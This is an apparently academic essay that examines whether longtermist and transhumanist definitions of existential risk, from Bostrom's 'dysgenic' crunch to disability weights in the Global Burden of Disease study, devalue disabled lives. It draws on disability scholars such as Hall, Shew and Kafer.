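The best textual evidence of this fear is a short entry in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which lists "dysgenic" pressures (his quotation marks) as a possible existential risk. He classes them under "crunches", the scenarios in which people survive but never become posthuman. He suggests that an advanced society may need a large enough share of "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children. If this continued for a long time, he writes, we might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species", *homo philoprogenitus*, or lover of many offspring.

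This is the eugenicists' forecast without the part about medicine and charity. The catastrophe is that the new species would not be clever enough to maintain an advanced civilisation and develop it further. Nobody dies in this scenario, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that members of the new species would be unhappy. He doesn't mention intellectual disability, but the outcome he describes is a population less intelligent than ours, and a reader with an intellectual disability could reasonably wonder what he thinks of her.

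The correlation in the entry is also not enough to show evolution. Women who spend their twenties at university may have fewer children because they start later, even if genes have no effect on who goes to university. Selection can lower intelligence only if the people who have more children also differ genetically in a way that affects it.

Bostrom then gives three reasons not to worry. First, IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century (the Flynn effect), although he adds that researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Second, he expects genetic engineering to soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. Third, natural evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot" long before evolution had a significant effect.

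Simple arithmetic shows how slowly a genetic decline in IQ would happen. Breeders estimate how much a trait changes per generation by multiplying the gap between the parents' average and their whole generation's average by the share of that gap that their children inherit. To use invented numbers, suppose that parents, counted once for each child they have, score one IQ point below their generation on average, and that their children inherit half of that gap. The average would then fall by half a point per generation. At thirty years per generation, a drop of fifteen points would take nine hundred years. Measured scores in many countries rose by something like three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is far too fast for genes to be the cause.

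Bostrom gave dysgenic decline no probability of its own, but he said he had tried to list the risks in each category roughly in order of probability, and it comes third among the crunches, after resource depletion and a static world order. He thought a crunch of any kind was much less probable than a sudden extinction and should not play a dominant role in our thinking. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. So dysgenic decline contributed almost nothing to his case for taking existential risk seriously.

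Critics are right, though, that Bostrom dismisses the forecast without questioning the judgement that a less intelligent humanity would be a disaster. One reason he isn't worried is that parents will be able to select for intelligence themselves. His confidence also depends on continued progress, and he adds that if technological and economic development slowed substantially, we would have to look more closely at crunches. Enhancement therefore comes into the field's founding paper partly as an answer to a eugenic worry.

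### What became of the idea

Bostrom's later writing on the long-term future uses the same facts for different purposes. Bostrom (2009) discusses the Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control and have many children. He argues that if human circumstances stayed as they are, groups like this would keep growing until population outran resources, as Malthus predicted. The Hutterites' intelligence plays no part in his argument. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers how evolution might end the human world gradually, "not with a bang but a whimper". He sets aside the scenarios in which evolution makes life less complex, so the danger he has in mind is no longer a less intelligent species.

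But the old claim persisted. Truthdig reports that Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote in a 2017 book chapter that "IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies", and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s in support. According to one of those papers, earlier studies had missed the pattern partly because they left out people who were not white. Bostrom had also published a paper in 2014 about selecting embryos for intelligence over ten rounds, with possible gains of up to 130 IQ points. Here the emphasis had shifted from preventing a decline in intelligence to increasing it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* discusses his interest in such technologies under the heading "Eugenics to Guard Against Apocalypse".

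Truthdig's examples from the wider community are mixed. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many longtermists admire, wrote that "dysgenics is real" but too slow to be apocalyptic, which is roughly Bostrom's position in 2002. Torres also cites a 2019 post about falling IQ scores in Norway by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky was alarmed by the fall, but he observed that scores were falling within families and concluded that dysgenic reproduction was not the cause. His post is therefore a poor example of the eugenic forecast being carried on.

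### "We see the skulls"

David Manheim replied to the critics from inside the community in *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His title refers to an earlier post in which Alexander said that the rationalist movement had already heard the obvious objections to it and had promised not to repeat the mistakes. Manheim calls it "indisputable" that efforts to avoid existential risk have racist or eugenic precedents, but "farcical" to say that transhumanism is the same as eugenics.

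Manheim argues that critics have looked at the roots of longtermism while ignoring what longtermists do and why they do it. Many of them came to the subject through Peter Singer's arguments for helping the global poor, and they still pledge part of their income to charity. This is a good answer to the claim that longtermists are secretly eugenicists. But Manheim grants that it is "obviously less than a full response", since people with generous motives can still promote flawed and dangerous ideas. Harper points out that Haldane opposed imperialism and Julian Huxley spoke out against the Nazis, yet both believed in eugenics.

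In the comments, one reader challenged critics to name something longtermists had done that harmed a particular group. Manheim answered that longtermism is still mostly theory, so it would be strange to excuse it because its harms are hypothetical. Both points apply to Bostrom's dysgenic entry. It does not propose stopping anyone from having children, whereas the Californian officials sterilized thousands of people. But it did put an old idea about the danger of less intelligent people into a paper that a new field would treat as its starting point.

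Disability hardly comes up in this exchange, which is mainly about race and global poverty. The transhumanist statements quoted in Truthdig have the same gap. The World Transhumanist Association condemned the coercion in earlier eugenics and rejected its "racialist and classist assumptions". In an essay, Bostrom called racism, sexism, speciesism, belligerent nationalism and religious intolerance unacceptable. Neither list includes prejudice against disabled people. This may only reflect the vocabulary of the time, when few people outside disability studies talked about ableism. But disabled people were the central targets of negative eugenics, and a movement that wants to show it has learned from that history should acknowledge this.

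### Parents, states and "velvet eugenics"

Defenders of enhancement usually argue that a parent choosing between embryos is different from a state forbidding people to have children. Philosophers call such choices by parents liberal eugenics. *Three models* identifies two great evils in past eugenic policies: they implied that the lives of less healthy people have less value, and they were imposed by force. Leaving the choice to parents removes the force, but it may still imply that those lives have less value.

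Free choice is also hard to protect from pressure. Anomaly (2018), in *Defending eugenics*, argues that as selection gets easier, parents will find it harder to justify "rolling the genetic dice", because their children's traits affect other people too. Lakshmanan (2018), in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, objects that thinkers such as Bostrom and Julian Savulescu leave these decisions to individuals and then tell them what they are obliged to choose. Savulescu's principle of "procreative beneficence", for instance, is that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. A moral obligation is still very different from a compulsory operation, because parents who disagree with Savulescu remain free to have the baby they want.

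Supporters of parental choice also can't promise that the state will stay out of genetic selection. In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas (2014) consider a system in which parents choose their children's genes with little interference. If every couple selects for height because tall people have an advantage, nobody gains the advantage, but everyone has paid for the selection. Gyngell and Douglas find a plausible case for state intervention when individual choices together harm society. Such intervention could limit selection as easily as require it, so it need not lead back to a program like California's.

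Disability scholars argue that eugenic pressure can exist without state involvement. In *'Enhancing' future generations with CRISPR is a road to a 'new eugenics'*, Garland-Thomson worries that people will use gene editing to remove features that they consider abnormal in their time and place. She calls this "velvet eugenics" because the market, medical advice and ordinary expectations can all push parents in one direction while each parent seems to choose freely.

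Suppose a pregnant woman learns that her child will have Down syndrome. Her doctor's leaflet lists only medical problems, the local school has no place for such a child, and her relatives keep asking what she is going to do about it. If most women in her town face the same pressures, very few children with Down syndrome will be born there, even though nobody has ordered an abortion or forbidden a birth. *Prenatal Screening, Reproductive Choice, and Public Health* notes that many people accept that eugenics, depending on how it is defined, need not be authoritarian or run by a state. Some doctors respond by judging a screening programme's success on how well informed the decisions are, instead of on how many disabled children are born.

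The idea of velvet eugenics explains how a eugenic result could come about without eugenicists. It becomes less useful if it covers every choice that society influences, because society influences every choice about having children. A better test is how a woman is treated if she declines to select her child's traits. She had a real alternative if her child gets a school place and decent care, but her freedom was worth much less if she faces blame and a large bill. Either way, Garland-Thomson's objection applies to Bostrom's suggestion that parents will select for intelligence. It doesn't apply to a researcher who wants to stop an engineered virus, because stopping a virus doesn't involve choosing who will be born.

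### What the history is evidence for

Eugenicists predicted that intelligence would decline, and they were wrong. Measured intelligence in America rose during the same decades that California was sterilising people to protect the nation's intelligence. Anyone who now forecasts a hereditary decline should therefore face hard questions about the evidence, especially if they also propose a policy. This history also gives people outside the field good reason to ask what its members mean by a desirable future, and why the field's own historian left eugenics out.

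None of this changes the probability of human extinction. Bostrom estimates that an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years. Astronomers can check that figure by studying craters and counting objects in nearby orbits, and Galton's opinions don't affect the result. Similarly, the danger from an engineered virus depends on what laboratories can make and how quickly doctors can respond.

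The history can't show how bad extinction would be either, although whether suspect origins can ever undermine a moral belief is a separate question. Wanting a better kind of human can make someone care less about preventing human extinction. Bond looked forward to the extinction of people he considered degenerate. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025) begins with the technology investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. A person who wants to replace humanity with something better has no special reason to mind if the last humans die out afterwards. People who do mind, and who want humans of every kind to go on living, disagree with the eugenicists about which kinds of people should exist, which was the eugenicists' main concern.

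## Does "humanity's potential" make human limits a catastrophe?

Someone can want every kind of human to survive and still define catastrophe in a way that ranks human lives below other possible ones. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any permanent and drastic loss of our potential, so what counts as a catastrophe depends on what he thinks we could become. If we could become something far better than human, people who stay human forever might count as victims of a catastrophe, even if they are healthy, free and fond of their lives.

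### The catastrophes that leave people alive

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into bangs (sudden extinctions), crunches, shrieks and whimpers. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" inspired these names. In 2013 Bostrom used four new classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The table covers the classes in which people or their descendants survive, at least for a time. "Posthuman" here means having capacities far beyond those of any present human.

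| Class | What happens | Is it enough that people keep their present capacities forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Crunch (2002) | Human life goes on but never becomes posthuman | Yes |
| Shriek (2002) | People become posthuman, but only in a very narrow form | No |
| Whimper (2002) | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | No |
| Permanent stagnation (2013) | Civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off before technological maturity | Only if technology levels off too |
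| Flawed realisation (2013) | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal way that nobody can repair | Unclear |
| Subsequent ruination (2013) | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them | No |

The crunch is the clearest case for the critics. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that permanently stops technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and most people would dislike that future for other reasons. But another is "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world proves too hard. Human life continues in this scenario, and nobody has to starve or be oppressed.

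The 2013 classes depend instead on technological maturity, which concerns what a civilisation can do. A civilisation that could redesign its members' bodies but chose not to would not have stagnated. However, Cremer and Kemp point to a sentence in the same paper where Bostrom says that permanently removing any chance of transforming human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

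We can imagine three worlds in which a billion people with bodies and minds like ours live good lives on Earth for a billion years. In the first, researchers try to enhance human beings and never learn how. In the second, a government destroys the research and makes sure nobody can restart it. In the third, people know how to enhance themselves, discuss it in every generation, and choose not to.

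The first two worlds are crunches. The third is harder to call a loss of potential, because its people could change their minds next year, yet all three worlds contain the same lives. If what matters is how much value the future contains, Bostrom should regard the third world as just as bad as the other two. If what matters is keeping the option open, he need not object to the third, and the critics have much less to complain about. His wording in 2002 suggests that the amount of value matters, and his discussion of foreclosure in 2013 suggests that the option does, but his 2013 arithmetic counts only value.

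### If a posthuman future were a thousand times better

If a permanently human future has a value of 1, a posthuman future a value of 1,000 (an invented figure) and extinction a value of 0, the first answer implies that staying human forever loses 99.9% of the possible value and extinction loses 100%. On these figures, the death of every human being is only slightly worse than everybody carrying on as they are.

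The figures look even stranger when used to make a decision. Suppose humanity can either stay human for certain or take a gamble with a 99.8% chance of killing everyone and a 0.2% chance of a posthuman future. The expected value of the gamble is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, twice the value of staying human. Someone who accepts the figures and always maximises expected value should take the gamble.

Bostrom doesn't recommend gambles like this, but his rule of thumb, "maxipok", favours taking this one. The rule is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. If permanent human life counts as a disaster, then, as *Endgame Philosophy* puts it, "To just be okay is not okay." Staying human then has no chance of an okay outcome, while the gamble has one chance in five hundred.

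The gamble is a little like a real choice. In The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Woods observes that these thinkers see superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, as both the goal and the worst danger. How much danger they should accept in pursuing it depends partly on how bad it would be never to achieve it.

So it matters whether a number like 1,000 comes from more lives or better ones. Human limits would explain the whole loss if the posthuman future contained the same number of people and each life was a thousand times better, and none of it if there were a thousand times as many people, each no better off than we are. Suppose instead that there are 500 times as many lives and each is twice as good. Unenhanced people who settled other planets would then achieve 500 of the 1,000 and lose half the value, while enhanced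 people who stayed at home would achieve 2 and lose 99.8%.

Bostrom estimates the number of future lives. His cautious figure is 10¹⁶ if humanity stays on Earth. He also estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, which is 10³² lives of a century each. That is ten thousand trillion times as many people, with no improvement to any of them. On this comparison, people could keep their human bodies without losing any of this potential, but they would lose nearly all of it by staying on Earth.

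His estimate of 10⁵² lives is different because most of those lives belong to minds that run on computers. They outnumber the biological lives in his other estimate by 10²⁰ to one. A humanity that kept its bodies would lose almost all of this value even if it settled every planet within reach. This is because bodies take up more room and energy than programs do, not because life in a body is worse. Ability doesn't affect the sum either, since an emulation of a woman with Down syndrome and an emulation of a chess champion count as one life each. A critic who cares about embodied life won't find this very comforting, but she should object to adding up lives, because nothing in the sum so far ranks bodies.

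Some longtermists also doubt that futures divide neatly into the superb and the nearly worthless. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that maxipok depends on that division, and that people can improve the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk, such as influencing which values and institutions become locked in. If a posthuman future were only twice as good as a human one, staying human would lose half the value. The definition doesn't settle whether that would be a catastrophe because, as Cremer and Kemp complain, nobody has specified how severe a loss of potential has to be.

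### Does humanity have a duty to become posthuman?

Joshua Schuster, a literary scholar, and Derek Woods, who works on media and the environment, give the fullest version of the charge in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They argue that the usual definition of existential risk turns a posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation. They write in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* (2021) that Bostrom's view implies it would be "an existential failure to remain merely human".

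If a permanently human future is an existential catastrophe, humanity as a whole ought to avoid it, and it's fair to call that an "obligation". But it doesn't follow that any particular person has to change.

*Endgame Philosophy* overstates the case in one respect, by presenting much longer lives, the end of most suffering and minds well above the present human maximum as things humanity must achieve to escape a plateau. In the 2009 paper it draws on, Bostrom requires only one item from a longer list, which also includes a population of more than a trillion people. So a population that size, with today's bodies and today's proportion of disabled people, would meet his definition of a "posthuman condition".

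Schuster and Woods object first to the metaphor of a plateau. They repeat a story about Picasso, who is supposed to have said of the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have invented nothing." People don't think less of those paintings because the painters had no metal tools, and a civilisation whose technology levelled off could keep changing in its art, its ethics and its relations with other species. Bostrom could reply that posthumans would have better art too, but he would have to defend that claim separately, since technological progress alone doesn't establish it.

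Their second objection is that care and responsibility depend on fragility. They rely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that "only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible". In Jonas's view, we owe future people a world they can live in, and we must not make permanent decisions about the human condition on their behalf. But we have no duty to perfect them or to end all suffering. This is a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on a posthuman standard.

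Schuster and Woods also report a good objection to their own view. Ray Brassier, a philosopher who wants to use technology for socialist ends, asks why it is reasonable to accept birth, suffering and death as unchangeable. A man with cystic fibrosis may not feel that his fragile lungs give his life its meaning, and he would probably want the new drug. Schuster and Woods don't object to the drug, and they say that technologies that help people live together made past disasters survivable. But then they can't want to protect fragility as such, and they don't say which fragilities are worth keeping.

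Jonas's alternative also has a problem with disability. He wants the world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name", by which he means beings with the capacity for responsibility. A woman with a profound intellectual disability may never have a duty to anyone. If humanity deserves to continue because it can bear duties, that reason does not apply to her, and an appeal to intelligence would exclude her in the same way. Schuster and Woods cite Colebrook approvingly against Bostrom's emphasis on intelligence, but Colebrook could make the same complaint about Jonas.

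### What any of this has to do with disability

Bostrom's defenders can say that everyone has these limits. His threshold for a posthuman mind is two standard deviations above the current human maximum, so a professor falls short of it just as a man with an intellectual disability does. By that standard, the difference between the two is small. The idea of a posthuman future might even undermine the pride some people take in being more able than others.

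In *Vile Sovereigns in Bioethical Debate*, the philosopher Melinda Hall (2013) argues that transhumanists adopt a traditional ranking that puts the mind above the body and cognitive ability above other abilities, and extend it beyond current human abilities. In her view, they assume that extra capacities bring extra well-being, and they treat vulnerability as a defect. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman narrator describes the human body as a "self-combusting paper hut" and urges the reader to build a more secure home. Hall replies, as many feminist philosophers do, that everyone depends on other people, although society hides some people's dependence and exposes that of others.

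This strongly supports her claim about ranking. It gives weaker support to the claim in Hall's dissertation (2013) that the quest for enhancement is "at least partially motivated by the rejection of the disabled body". A writer may want to live for five hundred years because he doesn't want to die at eighty. Hall's *The bioethics of enhancement* also examines the claim that people have a moral obligation to expand their capacities. Anyone who makes that claim, whatever their motive, needs some account of which capacities count as greater.

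Hall says that transhumanism and disability have a complicated relationship. Gregor Wolbring, a disabled scholar and activist, calls himself a transhumanist. Transhumanists often present disabled people as pioneers, since many already use prosthetics and other assistive technology. Wolbring hopes that a greater variety of bodies will gradually reduce prejudice, while the philosopher David Wasserman fears that enhancement might strengthen it by encouraging people to rank capacities. Who is right will depend on how people use the technology.

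Hall's reading of Bostrom's "opportunity range" leads to a more precise objection. Bostrom pictures two concentric circles, the smaller containing everything a human life can offer and the larger containing everything open to a posthuman. This picture makes opportunity depend on capacity. Wells-Jensen and Beard use Hall's distinction between raising people's ability and widening their opportunity. For example, if a deaf man wants to follow his town council's meetings, a device that let him hear would raise his ability, while captions would widen his opportunity without changing his hearing.

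The same contrast applies to a whole species. People have never lived in a world where everyone could use their capacities fully, so humanity could realise much more of its potential without changing anyone's biology. Raising ability can also narrow opportunity for some people. If most office workers had perfect memories, employers might stop writing instructions down, and a worker with an ordinary memory would have trouble keeping her job. This reply has limits, since no arrangement of society will let anyone live for five hundred years. But a future with fixed human capacities need not be small or disappointing.

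Ashley Shew, a disabled philosopher of technology, calls the belief that technology should eliminate disability "technoableism". In *Against Technoableism* (2023), she argues that this belief reasserts the bias in favour of non-disabled ways of life while seeming to empower disabled people. She objects to who decides what technology is for, not to technology itself, and she wears a prosthetic leg. Journalists love to film a paralysed man standing up in an exoskeleton, but he may care more about a wheelchair he can afford to repair. Shew also expects disability to be common in the future, because pollution, climate change and new diseases will disable people. If she is right, forecasts of technological progress that leave out disability are inaccurate.

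In *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), Alison Kafer observes that if people see disability only as a tragedy, they will see any future that includes it as one to avoid, and a good future as one without disabled people. Her alternative, often called crip futurity, is to imagine futures in which disabled people are present and wanted. This doesn't require anyone to hope for more impairment. Kafer, who uses a wheelchair, admits that she has no wish to become more disabled than she is, and she supports public health measures that prevent illness and injury.

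Her criticism applies better to Bostrom's utopia than to his definition. A civilisation could have great potential under his definition and still include deaf people. But in the good future he describes, people are freed from frailty, and few, if any, seem to need help getting dressed.

Hall develops her alternative in a later chapter, which accepts "the risks of embodiment", according to the abstract in Biopolitical Philosophy's *New Chapter Published* (2019). This is reasonable if it means accepting that people will continue to break their hips, go blind and need one another. But an engineered virus is also a risk of having a body, and that would be a bad reason to accept one. A person can welcome a future that includes impairment and still want humanity to survive.

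### When limits are a danger

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raise a different concern about human limits, arguing that our moral limits could get us killed. People evolved in small groups, so they care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel little responsibility for harm that millions of people cause together. It is also much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good, and science keeps giving more people the means to do such harm. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs better moral motivation, and that researchers should look for drugs or genetic methods to supplement moral education. In a 2008 article, they suggested that such treatments should be obligatory if they ever became safe and effective.

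The danger is real, but it would be hard to remove with moral treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would kill everyone if they could, and that ten million people have learned how to make a suitable virus. On average, ten of them would be willing to use it. A treatment that cured nine out of ten would still leave one. If only a thousand people had the means, the expected number of willing killers would be 0.001, even without treatment. Restricting access to dangerous materials may therefore reduce the risk more than improving people's characters would, and it is easier to check.

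The philosopher John Harris objected that making wrongdoing impossible through treatment would remove the freedom that gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu can answer that most people already find it almost impossible to murder their neighbours and don't feel unfree. Schuster and Woods object to the proposal's politics. They see it as a quick technical fix from above that avoids the work of changing how people treat one another, and they want new forms of democracy and participation instead. The officials running an obligatory programme would also have the same moral limits as everyone else.

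The case that Persson and Savulescu are ableist is mixed. They worry about typical human beings, especially clever ones. In their 2008 article, they warn that cognitive enhancement could increase the danger by speeding up the growth of knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's old worry about a less intelligent humanity. But anyone running a programme of moral treatment would have to decide whose motives are deficient. Autistic people would have good reason to fear such a programme, because clinicians have often described them as lacking empathy, when many of them care a great deal about others and merely have trouble reading faces.

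This argument does not support the idea that staying human is a catastrophe in itself. If our limits matter because they might kill us, then a humanity that kept them and survived for a billion years would have escaped the danger.

### Dignity, freedom and an open definition

Bostrom addressed a related worry in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He was replying mainly to conservative critics of enhancement, such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, rather than to disability scholars. He separates two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, and he argues that humans and posthumans could both have it. Western societies have extended full moral status to women and to people without property without taking it from the men who already had it.

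This is a decent answer to the fear that unenhanced people would become second-class citizens, provided that future societies behave as Bostrom hopes. It doesn't answer the objection about potential, because a philosopher can support equal rights for unenhanced people and still regard a world where everyone is unenhanced as a catastrophe. Bostrom also uses "dignity" to mean a kind of excellence, which he thinks people have to very different degrees and posthumans might have to a higher degree. This does imply a ranking, but one of moral worthiness, in which a man with Down syndrome may well rank above an Oxford professor.

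Morphological freedom is the right to change one's body or to keep it as it is. Anders Sandberg, the best-known defender of this right, intends it to protect both people who want to change and people who refuse. It gives a disabled person a clear defence against anyone who wants to cure her by force. Schuster and Woods quote a transhumanist promise that enhancements should be "widely available" and that individuals should have broad discretion over them, but point out that wide availability isn't the same as free and universal access. A right against interference also doesn't require anyone to pay for the deaf man's captions, and it doesn't cover children, whose parents choose for them.

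Still, morphological freedom could answer more of the objection than its defenders have noticed. In the third scenario above, everyone is free to change but chooses to stay human. A defender who sincerely values this freedom should say that nothing has gone wrong there. In that case, only losing the choice could be a catastrophe, not staying human permanently. If she says instead that those people have wasted their potential, she respects each person's right to refuse but hopes that not too many people use it.

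Another reply is to define potential without describing an ideal body, as Ord does. As Cremer and Kemp explain, he treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, and he proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with its future. Disabled people can use a definition like this as well as anyone. A deaf philosopher could argue, for example, that a future in which the last sign language disappeared for good would have lost something of great value.

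Cremer and Kemp object that we have to know what our potential is before we can identify threats to it, whereas Ord postpones that reflection until the threats have gone. They also argue that making humanity safe will require choices between values, because people disagree about which risks are worth taking. And they think an apparently neutral definition can hide its author's assumptions, whereas Bostrom is at least open about his transhumanism. The last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses transhumanist expansion into space admiringly and at length, and Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, in their view without explaining why.

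Ord could partly explain this by pointing out that people without agriculture couldn't deflect an asteroid. Elsewhere in the book, he worries about a world that renounces technology for the same kind of reason: natural risks would eventually destroy it. But he also writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now might give up the greater part of its potential, which makes human limits relevant again. The disability objection doesn't defeat his definition, but it does partly apply to his picture of the best future.

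Cremer and Kemp admit an important exception to their point about what should come first. An asteroid strike would remove so many plausibly good futures that we don't need a full account of our potential before preventing it. The difficulty is serious for plateaus but much less so for extinction.

### Separating extinction from the choice of futures

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. Extinction ethics would cover how good or bad human extinction would be. Existential ethics would cover which forms of society are better or worse, now and in the distant future. The other two are more scientific, one covering what contributes to global catastrophes and the other what contributes to extinction. Cremer and Kemp think existing definitions conflate all four. Journalists, for instance, have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe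 as a one in six chance of extinction.

Suppose every country signed a treaty banning heritable gene editing forever. On Bostrom's approach, researchers might have to list the treaty as a possible existential risk, because it could prevent humans from transforming their biology. After the separation, a researcher on extinction risk would ask only whether the treaty made extinction more or less likely. Existential ethics would address whether the treaty was good for society, and a disabled activist could support it there without anyone accusing her of endangering humanity's future.

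The critique would then apply to fewer arguments. It would still apply to existential ethics whenever someone ranks futures by the abilities of the people in them, and to anyone who accepts a higher risk of extinction to reach a posthuman future sooner, as in the gamble above. It would also apply to some arguments in extinction ethics, because a person who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it prevents posthumans relies on the same ranking. But she could avoid the ranking by counting only ordinary human lives, and the loss would still be enormous on Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth. The critique wouldn't apply to estimates of how likely an engineered virus is, or to the judgement that it would be terrible if the virus killed everyone.

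Someone still has to decide which futures are worth wanting. Cremer and Kemp doubt that transhumanists are representative, and cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They want surveys of the wider public and deliberation among citizens. These would bring in more points of view, but a fair procedure can still start from an unfair assumption. Kafer gives an example from Marge Piercy's novel *Woman on the Edge of Time*, in which the people of a utopia hold an open, democratic debate about whether to breed children for desirable traits. They all take for granted that they should keep screening out birth defects, and no disabled people are at the meeting to disagree.

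## Does the case for survival count disabled lives as worth less?

People who assume that a good future would have no disabled people in it have already put a value on disabled lives, even if they never state a number. Health statisticians assign explicit numbers, called disability weights, which score the loss from a condition on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). The weight for blindness is 0.187. If longtermists used weights like this to value future lives, critics could point to the exact step in the calculation where disabled people count for less.

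### How blindness came to be 0.187

The weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares how much health people lose to different diseases and injuries. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life-years, which are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with a condition multiplied by the condition's weight. If 1,000 people are blind for a year, the study's statisticians record 187 lost years.

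In the 1990s a small group of health professionals set the weights, partly by answering a question called the person trade-off. In one version, they chose between keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for another year and keeping a larger number of people with some condition alive for a year. Someone who can't decide between 1,000 sighted people and 2,500 blind people is treating a blind person's year as worth 0.4 of a sighted person's, which gives blindness a weight of 0.6, roughly its weight at the time. Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected to the method in *The value of DALY life* (1999). The method clearly counted disabled lives as worth less, but it came from public health and had nothing to do with extinction.

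The study changed its method for the 2010 round. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes surveys of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and of another 16,328 people online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and said which was healthier. The statisticians assumed that people agree more often when the difference is larger. In a hypothetical case where two-thirds of respondents think a man with neck pain is healthier than a man with epilepsy, the model would place the conditions 0.43 units apart. If 95% think so, the distance would be 1.64 units.

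These comparisons show how far conditions are from one another but not how far they are from death, so some of the online respondents compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. On the current weight, preventing about 5,300 cases of lifelong blindness does as much for a population's health as preventing 1,000 deaths. This method improves on the old question because no respondent had to say whether a blind person's life was worth saving.

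Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from four European countries and estimated the disability weight for blindness at 0.187, with an uncertainty interval from 0.124 to 0.260. Later rounds of the study have kept that weight. The full list has grown to 440 health states in the *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights*, published by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the study.

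The figure is so much lower than 0.6 partly because the question changed. The study is now designed to measure only lost health, not other effects on welfare. According to *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"*, many respondents said that blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. This annoyed eye researchers. Flinders University reported that two Australian professors and their colleagues campaigned to have the weight reassessed, because the 2010 round had put blindness at 0.195, below neck pain at 0.221. The World Health Organization (WHO) later adopted 0.338 for its own use.

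The campaigners wanted a higher weight because it makes preventing blindness look more important. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* observes that the apparent global importance of cataracts fell substantially when the weight did. So a low weight may please a disability activist, but it may also mean that somebody goes without a cataract operation.

The results also depend heavily on wording. In the 2010 round, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. The statisticians then added to the description that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. The addition would be false in a town where everybody signs, so a large part of that weight reflects other people's inability to sign, even though the study was meant to measure health alone. Similarly, the description of blindness mentions great difficulty in leaving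 the house without assistance, which depends on the street as well as on eyesight. The Commission lists nine studies whose weights for blindness range from 0.173 to 0.600, and Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Does blindness count?*, ask whether being blind is really 17% or 60% as bad as being dead.

Disability weights can also differ between countries. The 2010 surveys matched one another closely, but *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that in a survey of 37,318 people, 55 of 226 comparable weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) used the same kind of comparison with 3,994 Dutch people to get national weights in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*.

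Disability weights bear on the claim that society values people by their intelligence. The general public gave intellectual disability a lower weight than health professionals had, and in the 2013 round even profound intellectual disability had a weight of 0.200, less than half that of a migraine. Salomon and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed because highly educated people see intellectual disability as a greater loss. The same may be true of philosophers who write about the future of intelligence, since most of them are highly educated.

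The study surveys the public instead of people who have each condition, partly because people adapt to their circumstances and may understate how much health they have lost. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure health, since a man who has adapted to losing his sight still can't see. But if the aim is to measure how good his life is, a method that ignores his adaptation will give the wrong result.

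### Do longtermists use these weights?

Most arguments for preventing extinction don't count disabled lives as worth less. Bostrom's sum has no discount for disability. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate the cost of saving a year of future life by preventing extinction, and they count every year in full. When William MacAskill asks in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) whether the future will be good, he relies on surveys of how happy people are, not on disability weights. Those weights matter far more to a charity choosing between treatments or an official rationing care.

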